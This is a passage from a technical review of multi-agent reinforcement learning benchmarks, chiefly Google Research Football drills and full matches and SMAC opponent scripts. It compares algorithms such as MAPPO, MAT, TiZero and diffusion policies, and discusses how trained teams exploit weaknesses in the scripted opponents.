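*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies GRF's rewards as frequent. This is fair for the checkpoint reward early in a match, but not for the scoring reward.

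### The opponent's strength setting

A scripted program controls the opposing team in every standard match. A number from 0 to 1 sets its strength, and Kurach and colleagues chose 0.05 for the easy level, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard. A higher number makes the program react and decide faster. Song and colleagues say the setting mainly changes reaction time and not strategy, so they tested each of their tasks at only one level.

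A hard opponent therefore plays much the same football as an easy one, but gives the agents less time. Weaknesses in its defenders' positioning might remain at the hard level, while a dribble that works because they turn slowly might fail. Researchers could check this by training a team at one level and testing it at another. The hard level is slightly below the maximum difficulty setting of 1.

The table shows IMPALA's average goal difference at each level in the full matches of 2019. With the checkpoint reward, it had trained for 500 million steps, about 167,000 matches or 19 months of continuous play.

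| Level | Strength setting | Trained with checkpoint reward | Trained with scoring reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 12.83 | 5.14 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 5.54 | −0.36 |
| Hard | 0.95 | 3.15 | −0.47 |

These figures count goals, not rewards, so the extra reward for reaching zones doesn't inflate the middle column. The checkpoint reward helped at every level. At the medium and hard levels, agents won comfortably on average with it and lost slightly without it.

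A margin of 12.83 goals means that the team scored, on average, at least once every 23 seconds of play. The policy controlled only one player at a time, so the result is evidence that it could dribble, pass and shoot well, but not that several learning agents can cooperate.

IMPALA's goal difference fell at each step from easy to hard with both rewards, so the opponent's difficulty levels are in the expected order. In contrast, SMAC's levels 5 and 7 were out of order in the experiments of Pantè and colleagues.

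However, equal increases in the setting don't produce equal increases in difficulty. With the checkpoint reward, the goal difference fell by 7.3 between easy and medium, or about 1.3 for each 0.1 increase in the setting, and by 2.4 between medium and hard, or about 0.7 for each 0.1. With the scoring reward, nearly all of the drop came between easy and medium, and the goal difference fell by only 0.11 between medium and hard.

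A team that has barely learned to attack will score few goals against either the medium or the hard opponent, so the small difference in its results doesn't mean that the two opponents are almost equally strong. IMPALA trained with the checkpoint reward could attack well enough to reveal a gap of more than two goals.

The goal differences also combine two effects of the opponent's difficulty. Kurach and colleagues trained a separate policy at each level, so the hard opponent was both harder to learn from during training and harder to beat in the final matches. A policy trained against the easy opponent might achieve a goal difference above or below 3.15 against the hard one.

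## Football drills as tests of cooperation

Full GRF matches take so long to learn that Kurach and colleagues also released 11 easier tasks, the Football Academy. Four have only one attacker, and one is a full-length match against opponents that can't run. The other six need several attackers, and researchers use these to study cooperation.

### Who stands where

A drill lasts at most 400 steps, or 40 seconds of play. By default, it ends early if the attacking team scores or loses the ball, or if play stops, for example when the ball leaves the pitch. The original corner drill, however, continues after the attackers lose the ball. The scripted opponent plays at medium strength.

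| Drill | Attackers | Opponents | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | Two at the edge of the penalty area, the one at the side with the ball | A defender next to the ball carrier, and a goalkeeper | Passing promptly to the free player |
| Run, pass and shoot | The same | A defender next to the player in the middle, and a goalkeeper | Drawing the defender away and timing the pass |
| 3 vs 1 with keeper | Three at the edge of the penalty area, the one in the middle with the ball | A defender facing the ball carrier, and a goalkeeper | Choosing a side and attacking from it |
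| Corner | A full team, with the ball at the corner flag | A full team | Organising many players in a small space |
| Easy counter-attack | Four, with the rest of the team running back towards the ball | One defender and a goalkeeper, with the rest running back | Moving the ball forward before help arrives |
| Hard counter-attack | The same | Two defenders and a goalkeeper, with the rest running back | The same, with less space |

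The first two drills differ only in where the defender stands. In "pass and shoot", the defender is beside the ball carrier and a teammate is free in front of goal, so the ball carrier should pass at once. In "run, pass and shoot", the defender is beside the teammate instead, so the ball carrier can run towards the goal and pass if the defender comes across to stop it. If it passes too early, the teammate is still marked, and if it waits too long, the defender may reach the ball first.

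Song and colleagues found that teams trained with different algorithms used much the same tactics in each drill. In 3 vs 1, the central player passed to one of the wingers, who attacked. In the counter-attacks, the players passed several times until the ball reached a winger, who shot. In the corner drill, a player in the penalty area moved into space to receive a high pass. The scores therefore mostly measure how reliably a team carries out one good plan against one scripted defence. They don't measure the passing itself, since a goal from a solo run counts the same as one from a series of passes.

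### One, two or three learned players

Kurach and colleagues tested how much learned teammates help in the 3 vs 1 with keeper drill. They trained IMPALA to control one, two or three players while the game's script controlled the others. The table shows the average score, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Players controlled | After 5 million steps | After 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|
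| 1 | 0.38 ± 0.23 | 0.68 ± 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 0.81 ± 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |

The drill ends after a goal, so the highest possible average score is 1, and an average of 0.86 means the team scored in roughly 86% of its attempts.

When the policy controls one player, it always controls whoever has the ball, so it makes every pass and shot. Controlling more players mainly lets it decide where those without the ball run. The rise in score from 0.68 to 0.86 is therefore a rough estimate of how much better learned runs are than scripted ones in this drill. Most of the score was available without any learned cooperation off the ball.

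Controlling more players slowed early learning, and after 5 million steps the one-player policy was ahead of the other two. The number of joint actions rises from 19 for one player to 361 for two and 6,859 for three, so there is much more to explore. Results at 5 million steps varied too much to tell whether three players learned faster than two. The final difference between two and three players is also small compared with the variation between runs, while the difference between one and three is clearer.

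### Seven algorithms on the same drills

Song and colleagues later ran a standardised comparison with one learning agent per outfield player. The small drills used two or three agents, and the corner and counter-attack drills used ten. The game's script controlled the goalkeeper, which has different actions from the other players.

They trained seven algorithms with five seeds each. Two of them, HAPPO and A2PO, are related to MAPPO and update the agents one after another to avoid conflicting changes. Training lasted 10 million steps for pass and shoot and 3 vs 1, 20 million for run, pass and shoot, and 30 million for the three large drills. The table gives each algorithm's highest average win rate, in per cent.

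| Drill | IPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | A2PO | MAT | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 93.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 73.7 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 58.1 | 68.8 |
| 3 vs 1 with keeper | 91.7 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Easy counter-attack | 85.7 | 88.9 | 78.0 | 80.9 | 89.3 | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| Hard counter-attack | 71.6 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
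| Corner | 50.4 | 50.5 | 47.9 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 20.0 | 28.8 |

The 3 vs 1 and pass-and-shoot drills barely distinguish between the policy-gradient methods, which all had win rates between 87% and 97%. A 90% win rate on 3 vs 1 therefore shows only that a new algorithm works about as well as IPPO.

A drill's difficulty depends on where the players stand as well as how many there are. Moving one defender lowers MAPPO's result from 92.9% in "pass and shoot" to 66.0% in "run, pass and shoot", even with twice as much training. Song and colleagues suggest that the closer defender puts the attackers under more pressure.

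IPPO and MAPPO did equally well in the corner drill, which fits with every agent already seeing the whole pitch. MAT, the Multi-Agent Transformer, had the best score on five of the six drills and led by 11 points in the corner drill. Unlike the other methods, it doesn't have the players choose their actions separately, which may help. Song and colleagues instead attribute its results to transformer networks being better at learning how the parts of their input relate to each other, but their experiment doesn't test the two explanations separately.

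QMIX and QPLEX did badly on the large drills, and their results varied a lot between runs. Song and colleagues think that value-based methods struggle with so many joint states and actions. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because they took the settings for both methods, and an addition that encourages exploration, from an earlier paper, while some of the policy-gradient settings varied by drill. Since tuning made such a difference to QMIX on SMAC, these low scores are weak evidence about what it could achieve in football.

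### Why corner is harder than the counter-attacks

MAPPO succeeded in 81% of hard counter-attacks but only half of corners. The number of joint actions can't explain this difference, because the corner and counter-attack drills all have ten learning agents with the same 19 actions.

Song and colleagues explain the difference between the counter-attack and corner drills by where the players stand. In a counter-attack, four attackers are near the opponents' goal and their six outfield teammates are far behind them. Those six hardly affect the next few seconds of play, so the algorithm can concentrate on the four. In a corner, all the players are close to the ball, so a teammate who runs the wrong way can bring a defender into the space where the pass was going to land.

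Kurach and colleagues had also found corner the hardest drill in 2019, and suggested that this was because the attackers face a full team and the opponents can score too. Song and colleagues ended the drill when the attackers lost the ball, so the opponents could not score, and corner was still the hardest. This supports the idea that crowding makes the drill hard. However, they did not vary the number of nearby players directly, and a high pass into a crowd may also be harder to learn because its result is less predictable.

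### The effects of reward, inputs and shared networks

Song and colleagues repeated the drills with different training choices and averaged the results over the five policy-gradient methods.

Adding the checkpoint reward to the reward for goals gave better and steadier results on all six drills. With it, the agents probably spend less time on actions that lead nowhere.

The extra inputs that Song and colleagues designed, such as the relative position of the nearest opponent, also helped most methods. MAT, however, did about as well with the standard 115 numbers in the corner and counter-attack drills, perhaps because its network can compute such relationships from them.

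Sharing one network among all the agents had mixed effects. Separate networks did slightly better in some of the small drills but worse in the counter-attacks, and they took much longer to train. Separate networks may help two attackers specialize as passer and shooter. A shared network can learn from every player's experience when there are ten agents, six of them far from the ball.

### Different tasks under the same name

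The rule change in corner also makes scores from the two versions hard to compare. Because the drill now ends when the attackers lose the ball, they can't concede a goal, but they also can't win back a cleared ball and shoot again, as they can in the original version. The change could therefore raise or lower the share of corners that end in a goal, and Song and colleagues did not train a team under both rules.

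The measures differ too. Kurach and colleagues reported average goal difference. If a team scores from 60% of its corners and concedes from 10%, its average goal difference is 0.5 and its win rate is 60%.

Papers also describe the same drills differently, which can cause confusion. Song and colleagues call 3 vs 1 with keeper a "4 vs 2" game because they count both goalkeepers. Kurach and colleagues use "4 versus 2" for the hard counter-attack, where they count neither. They also say the hard counter-attack has one more defender than the easy one, while Song and colleagues say that only the defenders' positions change.

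*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) uses the names academy_3_vs_2 and academy_4_vs_3. If the goalkeeper counts as an opponent, the first would fit 3 vs 1 with keeper and the second would fit the hard counter-attack.

S2Q is meant for situations where a team has settled on one plan and a different one becomes better. In a simple example, two agents each choose A, B or C, and matching on A earns a reward of 8, on B 7 and on C 6. After training, the rewards were changed so that A earned 6 and C earned 8. QMIX and a weighted version of it failed to switch to C, but S2Q switched because it keeps separate value estimates for the second- and third-best joint actions and continues to try them. A winger and a striker who have learned to use the near post would face the same problem if the far post became the better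 choice. On both football drills, S2Q learned faster than QMIX and the other methods tested, over five seeds.

Some studies also change what the agents can see. By default, GRF shows each agent the whole pitch, so messages about the state of the game would add nothing. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents only local observations in 3 vs 1 and in run, pass and shoot, and let them exchange messages. Before training, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote a program that determines what each agent sends to its teammates. The researchers used recorded games to check how well each agent could reconstruct the full state from its messages. GPT-4.1 then revised the program twice, first to add missing information and then to reduce the differences between what the agents knew.

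Bae and colleagues combined the messages with QMIX and compared the result with several other communication methods and with a version of QMIX that received the full state. They intended the full-state version as an upper limit, but their method beat it on the football drills. They suggest that the full state slows learning because it is such a long input, while their method compresses the messages into a short summary. If that is right, some of the improvement came from the compression, and the football results don't show how much the messages themselves helped.

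A third group of studies leaves out the checkpoint reward. Zhao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe GRF as a game with extremely sparse rewards for goals. Their method stores past states together with H(s), the highest total reward that ever followed a state like s. It pays the agents a bonus for reaching states that resemble successful ones. Some of these memories are misleading, because a team may have been in a bad position and scored by luck. The method therefore checks whether the memory of one state agrees with the memory of the next:

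Δ = |r + γH(s′) − H(s)|

It then multiplies the bonus by exp(−Δ²/2τ²), where τ controls how strict the check is. The agents get the full bonus if the two memories match exactly, and about 14% of it if Δ is twice τ.

On GRF, this raised the win rate by an average of 28 percentage points over EMU, the strongest earlier method of this kind. The gain is large, but it applies to training in which agents otherwise learn nothing until someone scores. It might be much smaller for teams that train with the checkpoint reward, which already guides them before their first goal.

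### Scores after 500 million steps

The most thorough recent results come from Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*. They ran all six drills with 20 seeds, using Song and colleagues' inputs and drill settings. Training lasted 500 million steps per drill, 17 to 50 times as long as in the 2023 comparison.

The diffusion policy chooses the whole team's actions together. It starts with a blank for every player and fills in the blanks over several rounds, taking into account the actions it has already chosen. The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) also takes earlier choices into account, but it goes through the players one at a time. The diffusion policy has no fixed order, so it can choose the striker's run first in one situation and the winger's cross first in another.

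At each update, the method calculates a target policy:

new probability of **u** ∝ old probability of **u** × exp(A(s, **u**)/λ)

Here A(s, **u**), the advantage, is how much better the joint action **u** is than the team's average result in state s, and λ controls the size of the change. With λ = 1, a joint action with an advantage of 1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to one with an advantage of 0. Ma and colleagues then train the diffusion policy to match this target. They tried both forward and reverse KL divergence as measures of the mismatch, and the win rates were within about 3 points of each other on every drill. The table uses the reverse version. The "one by one" column shows a simpler policy that chooses the players' actions in sequence but, unlike MAT, does not vary the player order in training.

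| Drill | MAPPO, Song and colleagues | MAPPO, Ma and colleagues | MAT, Song and colleagues | MAT, Ma and colleagues | One by one | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 92.9 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 100.0 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 97.6 | 68.9 | 97.9 |
| 3 vs 1 with keeper | 90.0 | 92.6 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 99.2 |
| Easy counter-attack | 88.9 | 71.4 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 70.8 | 98.5 |
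| Hard counter-attack | 81.3 | 64.2 | 87.0 | 87.1 | 35.2 | 98.2 |
| Corner | 50.5 | 54.7 | 71.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 97.1 |

The diffusion policy had a win rate of at least 97% on every drill, so with this much training a better method could hardly score higher. It beat MAT by about 10 percentage points in the counter-attacks, but by only 2.5 in corner, which Ma and colleagues also list among the drills where their method has a clear advantage.

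In the comparison with the diffusion policy, MAPPO scored 17 points lower in each counter-attack drill than it had in 2023, despite far more training. The two groups evidently trained MAPPO somewhat differently, and Song and colleagues' settings seem to have suited it better. The diffusion policy still beats MAPPO's 2023 scores, but by 10 and 17 points instead of 27 and 34.

With more training, MAT's win rate in the corner drill rose from 71.0% to 94.6%, and corner was no longer its hardest drill. Its scores in the counter-attack drills hardly changed, so corner apparently took longer to learn. More training doesn't seem to be enough for MAPPO, which gained only 4 percentage points in corner.

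One possible reason is that MAPPO's agents choose their actions separately. Knowing what the others are about to do should help when ten players move at once in a crowded penalty area, and MAT and the diffusion policy both have that information. The one-by-one policy has it too but never scored from a corner, which Ma and colleagues think is due to its fixed order of players. The networks could also explain the difference, since MAT and the diffusion policy use transformers, while Song and colleagues gave MAPPO a small, simple network. Neither group tested MAT-Dec, the version of MAT whose agents act separately. If MAT-Dec also won more than 90% of its corners, the network would be the more likely explanation. If it stayed near MAPPO's 55%, the joint choice of actions would be more likely.

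## Full matches with one agent per player

Most drills end when the attackers lose the ball, so a team can do well in them without learning to defend. A full match lasts 3,000 steps, compared with at most 400 in a drill, and play continues after goals and lost balls. The team has to stop attacks, win the ball back and move it up the pitch to reach the kind of position where a drill starts.

In an eleven-a-side match, agents usually control the ten outfield players and the game's script controls the goalkeeper. If the team scores a minute after winning the ball, its agents have together taken 6,000 actions in that minute, and they all receive the same reward of +1. An agent far from the ball learns very little from that reward about whether it ran to the right place.

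A match can also end in a draw. A team that wins half its matches may have lost very few of the others.

### TiKick and the action that hands a player to the script

*TiKick* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) built a team for the full match by training a network to imitate the choices of WeKick, a program that had won a 2020 competition with more than 1,000 entries. WeKick controls one player at a time, usually the one closest to the ball, while the script moves the others. Huang and colleagues trained the network on 21,947 matches they recorded of WeKick playing itself.

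When Huang and colleagues used such a network for all ten players, every player chased the ball and the team crowded together. WeKick had controlled only one player at a time, so the recordings contained no learned choices for the other nine. Huang and colleagues therefore allowed the 20th action, the built-in action, which leaves a decision to the script, and labelled every player outside WeKick's control with it.

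As a result, about nine in ten labels were the same. A network that always picked the built-in action would be right about 90% of the time, and plain imitation did learn to choose almost nothing else. To correct this, the researchers used a weighted loss for each recorded action u:

loss = −w · α(u) · log π(u | τ)

Here π(u | τ) is the probability the network assigns to the recorded action. The factor α(u) changes the balance between common and rare actions, and w is larger when the play that followed went better than expected. A second term penalised the network for choosing the built-in action for the player that WeKick had controlled. Huang and colleagues gave no weight to recordings with a total reward below 3.

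The final team won 94.4% of 500 matches against the built-in opponent and lost 2%. This is weak evidence of learned cooperation, because at every step the training data taught nine players to leave the decision to the script, and the extra penalty applied only to the tenth. A team that learned this perfectly would have one learned player and nine scripted ones, like WeKick. The script would then control players' runs without the ball, which are a large part of teamwork in football.

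Even the plain imitation team won 83.4% of its matches, although it mostly chose the built-in action. A fully scripted team should do about as well as a scripted opponent of the same strength, so a few learned decisions probably account for most of the imitation team's advantage. Removing the built-in action from the finished team would have shown how much the other players had learned. Huang and colleagues removed it only for drills, where they trained the network further with MAPPO.

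Song, Jiang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) that the built-in action also greatly speeds up the early stage of training from scratch, because the script often picks a useful move when an agent would otherwise explore at random.

### TiZero's curriculum and self-play

*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used neither recordings nor the built-in action. Training began with a curriculum of ten levels. At the first level, the players and the ball start near the opponents' goal and the opponents are weak, so even a poor team sometimes scores. Later levels start further from goal against stronger players, and the last requires the team to beat a whole opposing side. The opponent at each level is a copy of the team from the previous level.

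After the curriculum, the team plays against a growing collection of its own earlier versions. It first faces the latest version in 80% of matches, until it wins 80% of the time. It then faces opponents from the whole collection, meeting opponent j with a probability proportional to (1 − pⱼ)², where pⱼ is its chance of beating that opponent. A version it beats half the time therefore comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. This is meant to stop the team from forgetting how to beat older versions as it learns to beat the newest one.

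Lin and colleagues also changed MAPPO's learning rule. MAPPO limits the change in each agent's policy separately, while TiZero multiplies the ten agents' probability ratios and limits the product. If the limit is 1.2 and each agent becomes 2% more likely to repeat its part of a joint action, the product is 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22, which exceeds the limit even though each agent has barely changed. The new rule reduced graphics memory use in football from 196 to 121 gigabytes. The main comparison of the two rules' learning performance used other games, so it's unclear how much the change contributed to TiZero's football results.

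Training took 45 days on 800 CPUs and two A100 graphics cards. At the end of the curriculum, TiZero was still slightly weaker than the built-in team at the hard level, but it improved further through self-play. It then won 85.0% of its matches against a pool of learned and scripted teams and lost 6.5%. In October 2022 it ranked first on a public leaderboard, with a win rate of 95.8%.

Lin and colleagues counted passes and assists to find out whether this success came from teamwork or from expert control of a single player. The last row below shows assists per goal.

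| Average per match | TiZero | TiKick | WeKick | Built-in team, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 85.0% | 54.3% | 26.8% | 15.6% |
| Goals | 3.42 | 1.79 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Passes | 19.2 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Share of passes completed | 73% | 65% | 53% | 66% |
| Assists | 1.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Assists per goal | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

TiZero passed more often and more accurately than the other teams. But the built-in team made more passes than TiKick or WeKick and won least often, so passing more doesn't make a team effective. TiZero and the built-in team had the same number of assists per goal, so TiZero had more assists in total only because it scored more goals.

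The reward also directly encouraged passing. Besides +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, the agents received 0.05 for each successful pass before a goal, so 20 such passes were worth as much as a goal. They also received a small reward for keeping the ball and a small penalty for standing too close together. TiZero's passing may therefore reflect its designers' idea of good football as much as what wins matches.

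Replays provide more direct evidence of coordination. In one, TiZero's defenders form a line high up the pitch and catch an attacker offside. In another, a forward times its run to stay onside for a long pass. These are selected examples. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) later identified situations where TiZero made mistakes, some of them involving offside.

### IPPO against the strongest built-in opponent

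Beating the built-in opponent requires far less than TiZero's training system. In their *Empirical Study*, Song and colleagues trained IPPO from scratch with the standard 19 actions against the opponent at its maximum strength of 1.0. The agents shared one network, and the main experiments rewarded only goals.

The input mattered a lot. With the standard vector of 115 numbers, the agents did very badly, even with a mask that blocked unsuitable actions. A vector of 217 numbers, which included relative positions and details of the nearest teammate and opponent, worked best. A longer version that also covered offside and the state of the match slowed learning.

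The discount factor γ also had a large effect. With γ = 0.995, a goal 30 seconds away counts for 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22% of its value, and with γ = 0.99 it counts for 5%. Training was fastest and most stable with γ = 1, which doesn't reduce later rewards. Song and colleagues also treated each goal as the end of a training episode, so with γ = 1 the value of a position is the chance that the team scores the next goal minus the chance that it concedes it.

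With the lower discount factors, the critic's estimates became too pessimistic, and agents became very averse to situations where they might concede a goal. In one run that had failed with γ = 0.995, reducing the penalty for conceding from 1 to 0.2 was enough to produce a winning team.

The study's abstract puts training at "within 2 million steps", which can't be the total number of environment steps. Each round of data collection ran at least 100 matches in parallel, or 300,000 steps, and took about 70 seconds. At that rate, two million steps would take less than ten minutes, but the teams needed between 4.9 and 15.7 hours to reach an 80% win rate, which implies very roughly 190 to 360 million steps in total. The abstract may be counting steps per parallel copy of the game, since each copy would have played about 2.4 million in the slower runs, but Song and colleagues don't define the figure.

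### Five-a-side and eleven-a-side results

In the later benchmark that also covered the drills, Song and colleagues trained seven algorithms on five-a-side and eleven-a-side matches, with the scripted team again as the opponent. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or about 33,000 matches, and used both the scoring and checkpoint rewards.

Ma and colleagues returned to the full match in 2026, using the diffusion policy that had done so well in the drills. They again used the benchmark's inputs and settings, and trained for either 100 million or 1 billion steps. The table shows win rates in per cent. "Forward" and "reverse" are the two ways of measuring how far the diffusion policy is from its target.

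| Method | 5 vs 5, Song and colleagues | 11 vs 11, Song and colleagues, 100 million steps | 11 vs 11, Ma and colleagues, 100 million steps | 11 vs 11, Ma and colleagues, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 99.1 | 52.7 | – | – |
| MAPPO | 96.0 | 45.4 | 4.8 | 53.9 |
| HAPPO | 98.0 | 52.1 | – | – |
| A2PO | 95.0 | 50.1 | – | – |
| MAT | 99.3 | 59.7 | 10.2 | 91.3 |
| QMIX | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
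| QPLEX | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| One by one | – | – | 0.0 | 33.1 |
| Diffusion, forward | – | – | 68.5 | 98.1 |
| Diffusion, reverse | – | – | 0.0 | 99.4 |

The policy-gradient methods nearly solved five-a-side but won only about half of their eleven-a-side matches. Five-a-side has four learning agents and about 130,000 joint actions per step, while eleven-a-side has ten agents and about 6 trillion. IPPO did at least as well as MAPPO in both games.

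QMIX and QPLEX never won. The number of agents can't fully explain this, because QMIX scored in more than half of the counter-attack drills with ten agents but won no five-a-side matches with four. The length of a match and the need to defend are more likely causes. As in the drills, better tuning might also help.

Teams trained with only the scoring reward might keep the ball and never attack, as they did in five-a-side, because an untrained team's attacks rarely lead to goals. If an attack leads to a goal with probability p and to a conceded goal with probability q, its expected reward is p − q, while holding the ball earns 0. When p is close to zero, attacking seems worse than holding the ball, so the team doesn't practise it enough to improve. The checkpoint reward avoids this problem.

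The scoring reward caused less of a problem in eleven-a-side. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents control more players, so one of them is more likely to score by chance. A smaller penalty for conceding might also help in five-a-side. With a penalty of 0.2, attacking becomes worthwhile once p exceeds 0.2q.

The 2026 results show that a learned team can win almost every eleven-a-side match against the script. Both versions of the diffusion policy won at least 98% of matches after 1 billion steps, but after 100 million steps the forward version won 68.5% and the reverse version won none. Ma and colleagues explain that the forward version commits quickly to actions that look good, so it learns faster but can collapse if its settings are wrong. The reverse version changes more gradually and did slightly better in the end.

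The diffusion policy and MAT both coordinate the players' actions during the match, so their scores don't show what agents acting separately can achieve. MAPPO's 53.9% isn't a good estimate of that either, because IPPO's agents also act separately and reached 80% in the *Empirical Study* with well under half as many steps. MAPPO and MAT also did far worse after 100 million steps than they had in the 2023 benchmark, so the two groups' training must have differed in ways that affected the results.

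### How the winning teams play

All the algorithms that won in the 2023 benchmark learned much the same style of play. In attack, one player dribbled through a weak point in the defence and shot, while its teammates drew defenders away. In defence, the players moved forward together to catch attackers offside. Song and colleagues described the dribbling and shooting as sophisticated but wanted to see more passing and more varied tactics.

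The *Empirical Study* explains why this style works so well. An attacker can be offside only in the opponents' half. If all ten learned players run past the halfway line, any opposing forward left behind them has only the goalkeeper between itself and the goal, and a forward pass to it is offside. The built-in team sometimes fails to recognise this and plays the pass. The learned team gets a free kick and passes to a player who charges forward and shoots. Song and colleagues concluded that beating this opponent "does not reveal strong general skills".

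One of their later experiments shows how well this tactic works against the built-in team. They trained a series of teams against a mixture of the built-in team and earlier learned teams, with extra rewards for defending. The sixteenth team tried to play more sensibly by keeping two players back to defend, but it lost to the built-in team. The seventeenth gave up defending, went back to the offside tactic and won.

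The offside tactic requires all the players to act together, because one defender who stays behind can keep every attacker onside. But they don't have to respond to each other. Each agent can follow the rule "run forward when the opponents have the ball" regardless of what its teammates do. The decoys are also hard to interpret. A player who runs forward may draw a defender away because it has learned to make space for the dribbler, or only because it runs forward in every attack.

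Another reason for caution is that a team can win comfortably without several learned players who cooperate. In 2019, IMPALA controlled only one player at a time and beat the hard built-in team by an average of 3.15 goals. TiKick's average margin was 3.1 goals, though its opponent may have been stronger or weaker.

Counting passes and assists helps, and the benchmark includes a tool for this. It divides each match at every goal, then at every change of possession, and then at every pass, so researchers can see which players took part in an attack. These counts can still be misleading if the reward includes them. In the *Empirical Study*, Song and colleagues found that rewarding agents for passing produced more passes, but most were unnecessary and often lost the ball.

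A more direct test would replace some of a trained team's players with scripted ones and measure how many more matches it loses. If the team won just as often with nine scripted teammates, its win rate would mostly reflect the skill of the player on the ball. This test would be especially useful for the diffusion policy. Ma and colleagues report its 99.4% win rate but not its passes, assists or tactics, so it could be winning through much better teamwork or through a more reliable version of the same charge.

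## Results against opponents other than the built-in one

The offside tactic in football relies on a mistake by the built-in team, and opponents that timed their passes better could punish it. In both SMAC and GRF, researchers usually train and test a team against one scripted opponent, so a high score may come from exploiting a flaw in the script.

### Why beating the winner isn't enough

Kurach and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 with eleven-a-side matches at the medium level. They trained policy A against the built-in team, froze it, and then trained policy B against A. The table shows the average goal difference over five repetitions, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

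| Match | Goal difference |
|---|---|
| A against the built-in team | 4.25 ± 1.72 |
| B against A | 11.93 ± 2.19 |
| B against the built-in team | −0.27 ± 0.33 |

On average, B did no better than draw against the built-in team. Any single scale of strength would put B above A and A above the built-in team, so B should have won comfortably. If goal differences added up exactly, which they need not, B would have won by an average of 4.25 + 11.93 = 16.18 goals. Its actual result was 16.45 goals worse than that.

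As in rock-paper-scissors, the result depends on which two sides play, so no ranking can predict it. B learned to beat A's particular style of play and never faced the built-in team in training. A may be just as specialised, so its 4.25 goals are mainly evidence of how well it plays against the built-in team.

The choice of opponents can therefore decide which policy looks better. Suppose a share p of the test matches are against A and the rest are against the built-in team. A should draw with itself on average, so the two policies' average goal differences are:

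- A: 4.25(1 − p)
- B: 11.93p − 0.27(1 − p)

B is better when p exceeds 4.52/16.45, or about 27%. A researcher would therefore prefer A when testing only against the script and B when splitting the matches equally.

### The order inside SMAC's map files

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined how SMAC's enemy units behave. A script in each map file orders them to attack towards the allied team's starting point. On the way they shoot at allied units within sight, and the game keeps changing their targets according to a "hate value". If they arrive and find nobody to attack, they get stuck there.

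A team can exploit this by hiding until the enemies have stopped and then killing them one at a time. Deng and colleagues say that many trained teams win 3s5z_vs_3s6z this way. They don't count how many, but some of the high win rates on that Super Hard map may depend on it.

*SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight re-creation of SMAC, also reports a similar check of the original. In battles on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor, the allied agents acted at random and only the opponent's difficulty level changed. With the same random seed, the enemies behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. This is probably because StarCraft's built-in player never gives these units an order, so they follow only the one in the map file. This result is hard to reconcile with the difference Pantè and colleagues found between levels 5 and 7, although they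 used other maps.

### SMAC-HARD: several scripts instead of one

Deng and colleagues built SMAC-HARD, a benchmark that replaces the enemy's default order with a set of scripts. Language models plan strategies for both sides, write them as Python programs, and revise them after simulated battles. In each episode, the environment picks one of the enemy's scripts at random, with equal probability by default. Researchers can also write their own scripts or let a learning algorithm control the enemy.

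In a small experiment on 10m_vs_11m, mixing two opponent scripts made the task much harder. One script attacked the nearest marine and the other attacked the weakest. After 2 million steps, QMIX and MAPPO won all or nearly all their battles against either script alone. When the script varied at random, QMIX won 37% and MAPPO 39%.

The two scripts require opposite responses. A badly hurt marine should step back if the enemy attacks the nearest marine, but if the enemy attacks the weakest, the hurt marine should move forward and draw its fire while the others shoot. The agents have to work out which script they face during the battle.

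Deng and colleagues then trained five algorithms on SMAC's 14 standard maps and nine others. One of the algorithms, LDSA, is a value-based method that divides the agents among subtasks. The table shows the average win rate over all 23 maps. For the last column, teams trained only against the original script, for 10 million steps, and were then tested against the mixture.

| Algorithm | Original script, 2 million steps | Mixture, 2 million steps | Mixture, 10 million steps | Trained on original script, tested on mixture |
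|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDSA | 87% | 40% | 59% | – |
| QMIX | 78% | 38% | 58% | 12% |
| MAPPO | 76% | 42% | 57% | 11% |
| HAPPO | 73% | 26% | 37% | 5% |
| QPLEX | 65% | 31% | 33% | 8% |

With 2 million steps of training, LDSA and HAPPO lost the most, 47 percentage points each, and MAPPO lost the least, 34. Longer training helped most of the algorithms, but QPLEX gained little because its training collapsed on some maps. On the 3m map, where three marines fight three others, its win rate fell from nearly 100% after 2 million steps to 4% after 10 million.

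The last two columns help distinguish an opponent that is hard to beat from one that is only unfamiliar. MAPPO's win rate was 57% when it could train against the mixture and 11% when it couldn't, so a large part of its difficulty came from not having trained against these scripts. On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four algorithms tested this way won any battles.

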